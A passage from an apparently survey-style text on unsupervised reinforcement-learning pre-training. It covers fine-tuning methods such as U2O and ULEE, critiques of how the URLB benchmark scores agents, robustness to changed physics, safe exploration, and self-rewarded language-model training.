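A further experiment helps explain why regression falls short. The researchers searched for weight vectors using either the true reward or the BFM's linear approximation of it. Searching with the true reward consistently gave better policies, so errors in the approximation were a large part of the problem. Even with the approximate reward, searching on the stored data improved on the zero-shot policy, which means training had also left some policies suboptimal for the rewards they were trained to maximize.

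### One pre-trained model for several tasks

In *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Levine (2024) fine-tune the whole network, with good results. Their method, U2O, first trains HILP on a reward-free dataset, then finds the best weight vector by regression, and finally keeps that vector fixed while it trains the actor and critic on the task. For the Control Suite, the regression needs rewards for only 0.2 percent of the dataset.

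Between pre-training and fine-tuning, U2O rescales the task reward to have the same mean and spread as the intrinsic reward. Without this rescaling, performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning on tasks with frequent rewards, such as running, and final results were worse.

To test U2O, researchers pre-trained one model for each of four bodies and fine-tuned it separately for each of that body's four tasks. The fine-tuned models matched or beat agents that had been pre-trained on the same data with the task's own reward. On the largest maze, U2O's score rose during fine-tuning from 22 to 54 with one dataset and from 17 to 58 with another, while Cal-QL, the strongest specialised method, finished at 5 and 13. In a simulated kitchen, Cal-QL scored higher than U2O, 79 to 75 with one dataset and 80 to 74 with another.

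Training without knowing the task can be an advantage. Kim and colleagues attribute this to better internal features, since a critic that has to predict many different rewards can't discard information just because it is irrelevant to one of them. Their measurements support this explanation. A critic trained on a single reward had more similar features for successive states than one trained on many, a pattern that other researchers have linked to poor performance. Kim and colleagues expect less benefit when the dataset is narrow and already tailored to the task.

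In U2O, keeping the critic mattered more than keeping the actor, while the reverse was true for Rajeswar and colleagues' Dreamer agent. Unlike the Dreamer critic, U2O's critic takes a weight vector as input, so after regression it already predicts returns for a reward similar to the task's. U2O also matches the reward scale and keeps the original dataset available during fine-tuning. The dataset may be why full fine-tuning worked here and failed for Sikchi and colleagues, who kept none of the old data. The evidence on the critic comes from only two environments with four seeds each.

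### Learning how to adapt

Successor features prepare an agent for a new reward in a familiar environment, while ULEE, the method from *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, prepares it to explore and improve in environments it hasn't seen. ULEE's policy is a network with memory that receives all its past observations, actions and rewards over several episodes. The policy doesn't receive the goal as input, so it has to discover the goal from the rewards. It can change its behaviour from one episode to the next without updating its weights.

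Training maximises the discounted reward over all $H$ episodes, so a failed first episode can be worthwhile if it reveals something useful. The rewards come from goals the agent sets for itself. By default, a goal is a particular count of each kind of object in the grid, which the agent can reach by combining or changing objects.

A good training goal is one that the agent can reach after some practice but not every time. ULEE therefore measures difficulty only over the last $K$ episodes:

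$$d(g)=1-\frac1K\sum_{j=H-K+1}^{H}\Pr(\text{the agent reaches }g\text{ in episode }j)$$

If the agent has ten episodes and the last four count, reaching the goal in three of those four gives a difficulty of 0.25, even if it failed in the first six. A second policy explores each world to find candidate goals, and it earns more reward for finding states that would make difficult ones. A predictor estimates the difficulty of each candidate, since measuring it directly would take a full set of episodes. The agent then trains on a random candidate with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9, if there is one.

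The tests use XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with 13 × 13 cells, of which the agent sees 5 × 5 at a time. The worlds differ in their goals and the rules for what happens when objects meet. An episode lasts up to 256 steps. Within 20 episodes, ULEE reached more than twice as many unseen goals as random actions or DIAYN. Over 30 episodes, its average return rose to as much as three times its initial value. DIAYN adapted by trying its skills and keeping the best. Its results stagnated or declined with longer pre-training, while ULEE's kept improving up to 5 billion steps.

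Measuring a task's difficulty after practice worked better than measuring it on the first attempt, and the advantage grew on the harder sets of worlds. But in two of the three sets, ULEE earned no reward on 60 percent of tasks, even in the last ten of its 30 episodes.

Long fine-tuning did not solve all the tasks either. On the two harder sets of worlds, agents without ULEE pre-training solved at most 60 percent of tasks after up to a billion steps. Agents pre-trained with ULEE solved more, but still fewer than 80 percent.

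The choice of goals adds knowledge that a URLB agent doesn't have. In a separate test on older grid tasks, ULEE scored 0.75 on unlocking a door when its goals were based on object counts. With goals based on the exact layout of the grid, it scored 0.02, almost the same as random actions. In a large empty room, ULEE scored 0.23 with object counts and 0.53 with layouts, while DIAYN with layout-based skills did best at 0.73. Counting objects is much more useful for tasks that involve changing objects than for tasks that involve reaching a location.

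### Zero steps, tens of episodes or 100,000 steps

"Fast" adaptation can mean very different amounts of practice. The table counts only steps in which the agent acts and receives the task's reward.

| Method | Practice | What changes | What the agent has beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB, HILP | None | The weight vector | A dataset with some labelled states |
| LoLA | 20 episodes: 6,000 to 20,000 steps | The weight vector | A zero-shot policy and resets to any visited state |
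| ULEE | 30 episodes: up to 7,680 steps | The contents of its memory | Up to 5 billion steps in many worlds |
| URLB | 100,000 steps | All the weights | Up to 2 million steps of its own exploration |
| The Laplacian Keyboard | 200,000 steps | A new meta-policy | Policies trained on a dataset |

On the walker, a zero-shot policy can perform about as well as one trained for 100,000 steps. The zero-shot policies in *The Laplacian Keyboard* return 833 on walking, 327 on running and 604 on flipping, using joint readings, 50 features and the APS data. After 100,000 steps, URLB's from-scratch baseline returns 748, 325 and 538 on the same tasks, and its pre-trained RND agent returns 828 on walking and 515 on flipping. On standing, however, the zero-shot policy returns only 589, while an agent trained from scratch reaches 91 percent of the expert's return.

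Fine-tuning helps more on the quadruped, mainly in walking. URLB's RND agent reaches a return of 826 on walking after fine-tuning, compared with zero-shot returns of 470 with Laplacian features and 595 with FB. Both zero-shot policies still do much better than training from scratch, which reaches 229. On running, RND's 462 is only slightly better than the 425 and 428 of the two zero-shot methods.

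## What the benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A normalised score can exceed 100 percent, because the expert score used as the reference is only what one algorithm achieved after 2 million steps. On the walker's flip task, Rajeswar and colleagues' best agent scores 117 percent of what URLB's expert does.

Because the benchmark score is an average, a score above 100 percent on one task can offset a low score on another. The same agent earns 596 on the walker's run task, which is 75 percent of the 796 that URLB's expert earns. The agent's published average, which uses Dreamer experts instead, is 93.6 percent, and it would fall to about 90 if each task were capped at 100 percent. For someone who needs a robot that runs, the running scores are more useful than the average.

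The average also depends on which bodies the designers included. With joint readings as input, pre-training with Disagreement beats training from scratch by 21 points over all twelve tasks, but by only 8 or 9 without the quadruped. A third of the score comes from the arm, whose four tasks are really one task, reaching, with different targets.

The score measures the level an agent has reached at one moment, although Laskin and colleagues describe their evaluation as measuring how quickly an agent adapts. Two agents that earn 900 after 100,000 steps get the same score, even if one was already earning 900 after 20,000. The URLB paper plots learning curves that would show the difference, but the score doesn't include them.

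### What the interquartile mean hides

A few failed runs can pull down an ordinary mean. The CIC paper, by Laskin and colleagues, therefore uses the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the runs, as Agarwal and colleagues had recommended. Suppose eight runs score 0, 10, 70, 80, 80, 80, 90 and 90. The mean is 62.5 and the IQM is 77.5. If the two worst runs had scored 60 instead, the mean would be 76.25 and the IQM would still be 77.5. The IQM is also steadier than the median because it uses half of the runs rather than only the middle one or two.

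Discarding the worst quarter of runs works well for unlucky seeds, but the CIC paper pools the runs from all twelve tasks. With ten seeds per task, the worst quarter is 30 runs, the same number as in three whole tasks. A method that scores 80 percent on nine tasks and 0 on the other three would have an IQM of 80 and a mean of 60. DIAYN came close to this in URLB's results, where it averaged 10 percent on the arm's four tasks. An IQM would probably discard about 30 of those 40 runs.

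The CIC paper also reports the mean and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from the expert), which both take such failures into account. Its confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the runs within each task, so they reflect variation across random seeds but not the choice of tasks.

### How many tasks does it take to break even?

The score ignores the cost of pre-training. If pre-training takes $N_{\text{PT}}$ steps and saves $S$ steps on each later task, it breaks even after

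$$n=\frac{N_{\text{PT}}}{S}$$

tasks. Here $S$ is the number of extra steps an agent trained from scratch would need to reach the same return. In URLB, $N_{\text{PT}}$ is 2 million. If the pre-trained agent matches the expert after 100,000 steps, it saves 1.9 million, and pre-training pays for itself with the second task. If an agent trained from scratch would have caught up after 300,000 steps, the saving is only 200,000 and breaking even takes ten tasks. URLB has four per body.

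Shorter pre-training changes the result a lot. After only 100,000 steps of exploration, APS averaged 74 percent with joint readings, compared with 49 percent for training from scratch. If pre-training saved at least 100,000 steps per task, the savings on the first task would offset the steps used for exploration.

URLB's scores aren't enough to determine $S$, because they include only the from-scratch agent's return at 100,000 steps and the expert's at 2 million. A fairer baseline would divide the exploration steps among the tasks. With four tasks, each from-scratch agent would get 500,000 extra steps, for a total of 600,000. With 20 tasks, the total would be 200,000. Pre-training might still do better, and probably would on the quadruped, but URLB doesn't include this comparison.

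*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* argues that the pre-training overhead is spread over all potential downstream tasks. However, it is spread only over the tasks that somebody eventually needs solved.

Laskin and colleagues answer more directly by not counting reward-free steps. If each reward-free step instead counts as a fraction $\kappa$ of a rewarded one, the break-even point becomes $\kappa N_{\text{PT}}/S$. When $\kappa$ is 0, any saving is a gain. When it is 0.1, the case that needed ten tasks to break even needs one.

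A small $\kappa$ is reasonable when obtaining the reward takes most of the effort, for instance because a person has to judge every attempt, or when a robot would otherwise stand idle until someone decides what it should do. Fast simulation does not justify a small $\kappa$ by itself, because a simulator can compute the walker's reward with almost no extra computation. On a physical robot whose use is limited mainly by time and wear, $\kappa$ is close to 1.

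The score also leaves out computation. For each decision, Rajeswar and colleagues' planner predicts more than 30,000 transitions, while a DrQ-v2 agent runs its encoder and actor once. Both have the same practice budget because URLB counts only steps in the environment.

### Task information from the researchers

The agent sees no task reward during pre-training, but the researchers who design and tune it do. Laskin and colleagues ran a grid search over each method's own settings and picked the best-performing values. The paper doesn't define "best-performing", but it most likely refers to scores after fine-tuning. If so, task rewards helped decide how the agents explored, and nobody could run the same search without knowing the tasks in advance.

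Such a search also favours methods with more settings to try. Suppose ten settings are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring setting will then look 4.6 points better than it is, on average, unless the researchers rerun it with new seeds.

The later papers made larger design choices using results from the benchmark itself. Laskin and colleagues chose CIC's intrinsic reward by comparing four candidates on the walker and quadruped tasks, which make up eight of the twelve tasks in the final test. The best candidate beat the worst by 16 points. Rajeswar and colleagues adopted Latent Bayesian Surprise because it had done better in some of URLB's domains. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they mean that a high score partly reflects how well people fitted a method to this benchmark. One remedy would be to make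 all design choices on the walker tasks, then freeze the method before testing it on the quadruped and the arm.

The tasks also favour certain kinds of exploration. Six of the eight legged tasks reward walking, running, jumping or flipping, so an intrinsic reward that gets the body moving helps with them, though not with the arm tasks. URLB has no task in which most new movements would be mistakes, such as carrying a full cup. However, its episodes have a fixed length, so an agent can't pick up hints about the task from a fall ending the episode early.

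### When the body or the physics changes

In URLB, the body and physics are the same in both phases. Rajeswar and colleagues acknowledge that this suits agents with a world model, because what the model has learned remains accurate. They also tested cases where it does not, using camera images and the walker and quadruped walk tasks from the Real-World RL suite, which adds some of the problems of physical robots to the Control Suite.

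The agents pre-trained in the normal simulator and then practised for 100,000 steps in an altered one. The easy setting delays actions by 3 steps and rewards by 10, adds a little noise to the actions, and slightly varies the length of the walker's thigh or the quadruped's shin. The hard setting delays actions by 9 steps and rewards by 40. It adds action noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, where actions range from −1 to 1, and the walker's thigh length ranges from 0.15 to 0.55, compared with 0.225 to 0.25 in the easy setting.

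Pre-training still helped in every setting, compared with 100,000 steps of training from scratch. On the quadruped, in the easy and medium settings, the pre-trained agent beat a Dreamer agent that had trained from scratch for 1 million steps. That saves more than 900,000 steps per task, so the total saved would exceed the 2 million steps of exploration by the third such task. On the walker, the pre-trained agent came close to the long-trained agents only in the easy setting. Pre-training on data from random actions did much worse in the easy and medium settings, so the quality of exploration still mattered after the physics had changed. These results cover only walking, which has dense rewards, and may rest on as few as three seeds.

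### Pre-training in several environments

An agent can also prepare for change by pre-training in more than one environment. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, show that the obvious method, maximising the entropy of visited states averaged over the environments, can fail. If one environment is rare or hard to explore, the agent can neglect it and still get a good average.

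Their method, αMEPOL, maximises the average over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[H\mid H\le q_\alpha\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the states visited in one trajectory, and $q_\alpha$ is the value that a fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories fall below. Suppose 80 percent of trajectories take place in an easy world and 20 percent in a hard one. Policy A has an entropy of 5 in the easy world and 1 in the hard one, and policy B has 4 in both. Policy A has the higher average entropy, 4.2 against 4.0, but with $\alpha=0.2$ the objective is 1 for A and 4 for B.

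The first experiment used these proportions. The agent moved through four rooms on a slope. The slope helped it reach the far rooms in the common version and hindered it in the rare version. Mutti and colleagues then fine-tuned the policies on 50 random goals with TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In the rare version, pre-training on the average of the two versions was not significantly better than starting from random weights. αMEPOL did well in both.

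The pattern held for a four-legged body on a staircase. It usually faced wide steps going down and occasionally narrow steps going up, and the later tasks rewarded it for climbing to a given step. Agents that started from random weights or from the averaged objective learned almost nothing. αMEPOL's agent learned, but stayed below the best possible return. In a grid world with image-like observations, αMEPOL was slightly worse in the easy version and clearly better in the hard one, which reversed the effect of the controls. So robustness can reduce performance in the easy case, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the hard case is. Mutti and colleagues also designed their environments to be unbalanced, and they report one set of environments in which the plain average caused no such problem.

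### Behavioural foundation models in unseen physics

Zero-shot agents have no fine-tuning phase in which to adjust to new physics. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of forward-backward (FB) representations to the kind of averaging that hurt Grigsby and colleagues' humanoid. Suppose a door is on the left in half of the training worlds and on the right in the other half. FB averages the two cases into one prediction of where each policy leads, and the resulting policy can walk into the wall between the two door positions.

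Their remedy, Belief-FB, first lets the agent act at random for about one episode, without reward. A network turns the record of this episode into a vector $h$ that describes the current physics, and FB's forward network takes $h$ as an extra input. During training, Rotation-FB also draws the task vectors for each world from a region around that world's $h$, so that policies for different worlds interfere less.

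The table gives zero-shot results in environments with physics from the training set ("known") and in new ones. The maze layout is random, the wind pushes a four-legged body from different directions, and friction in the tabletop scene ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in testing.

| Method | Maze, known | Maze, new | Wind, known | Wind, new | Tabletop, known | Tabletop, new |
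|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.45 | 0.25 | 410 | 410 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| FB with a label for each world | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The third row matters most for judging benchmarks. An agent that receives a label identifying each training world performs best in known worlds and worst in new ones. A test that used the same physics in both phases, as URLB does, would have ranked it first.

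Belief-FB and Rotation-FB lose some performance in new worlds but remain well ahead of the other methods. For the wind, the learned vectors $h$ lie close to a circle, and their positions on it match the wind's direction, even for the four directions absent from the training data. This is good evidence that the network recovers the hidden cause and doesn't just memorise worlds. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of changes, and that random actions may reveal too little about a more complicated environment. For example, a walker that falls over immediately would learn little about how its legs behave when running.

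### Where researchers test now

Agents with a world model now score close to the expert or above it on URLB, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement and can't show which of two near-expert methods explores better. It is still useful for agents without a world model, which remain far from the expert, and running tasks are still hard to learn from images. Rajeswar and colleagues call for new benchmarks that vary both appearance and physics between pre-training and adaptation.

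Recent papers have moved in several directions, and only some of them add that kind of variation.

| Test | What is new in the task | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Control Suite bodies with ExORL data | The reward | *The Laplacian Keyboard* |
| The same, plus mazes and manipulation | The reward | Zheng and colleagues |
| XLand-MiniGrid | The reward, the layout and the rules for objects | *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* |
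| OGBench's tabletop scene with altered friction | The reward and the physics | Bobrin and colleagues |

Keller and colleagues use both the walker and the game Craftax, while SEMDICE and the diffusion-policy papers still use URLB's bodies. Bobrin and colleagues suggest XLand-MiniGrid and the large physics-task collection Kinetix as harder tests to try next.

The XLand-MiniGrid study also improves on URLB's reporting by giving the 20th and 40th percentiles of return alongside the mean. A method that performs poorly in hard environments would have a low 20th-percentile return, but an interquartile mean might not show the problem.

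The newer tests require more of an agent, but few of these papers use the same environment, budget and learner, so their scores can't be compared in one table. The same problem led to the creation of URLB.

### Harm during exploration

URLB's score doesn't count falls or collisions. A walker can crash in each of its 2,000 pre-training episodes without a penalty. On a physical robot these crashes would matter, and a novelty reward could encourage them. If a robot arm has never hit the table, its model predicts the first impact badly, so a reward based on prediction error gives the collision a high reward.

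Laskin and colleagues raise this risk themselves. Agents that explore without any task reward may develop behaviour that people don't want, and as robots become more capable they could damage themselves or their surroundings. The paper proposes research on keeping exploration within broad human preferences, such as not harming the environment. One standard way to express such a limit is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t^{\text{int}}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d,$$

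where $c_t$ is the cost of any harm at step $t$ and $d$ is the amount allowed. Someone has to define $c_t$ before exploration begins, so pre-training would no longer be free of human guidance, although one definition could serve for every later task. The limit applies to the average, which still permits rare but serious accidents. And an agent that can learn what is harmful only by trying it has to do some harm first.

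Safety Gym already provided a benchmark for learning tasks under safety constraints, but URLB has nothing similar for the reward-free phase. Reporting a count of harmful events with each score would be a modest start. It would also make the break-even calculation more realistic, because every broken gripper adds to the cost of reward-free training.

### Intrinsic rewards in language-model training

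Some researchers now train language models on rewards that the model computes for itself, such as its confidence in an answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Accuracy at first rose about as much as with correct labels, then fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The decline looks like the one in URLB, but these rewards do the opposite of curiosity, since they reinforce what the model already tends to answer. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, 22 stayed right or wrong, as they had started. They did find some transfer without further practice, as training on a problem with mostly wrong answers could still correct the model's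 answers to two others. However, their main experiments don't test adaptation in URLB's sense, which would require fine-tuning an intrinsically trained model on a new task with true rewards. In the closest comparison, of seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with true rewards, but that training was a separate run that didn't start from the intrinsically trained models.
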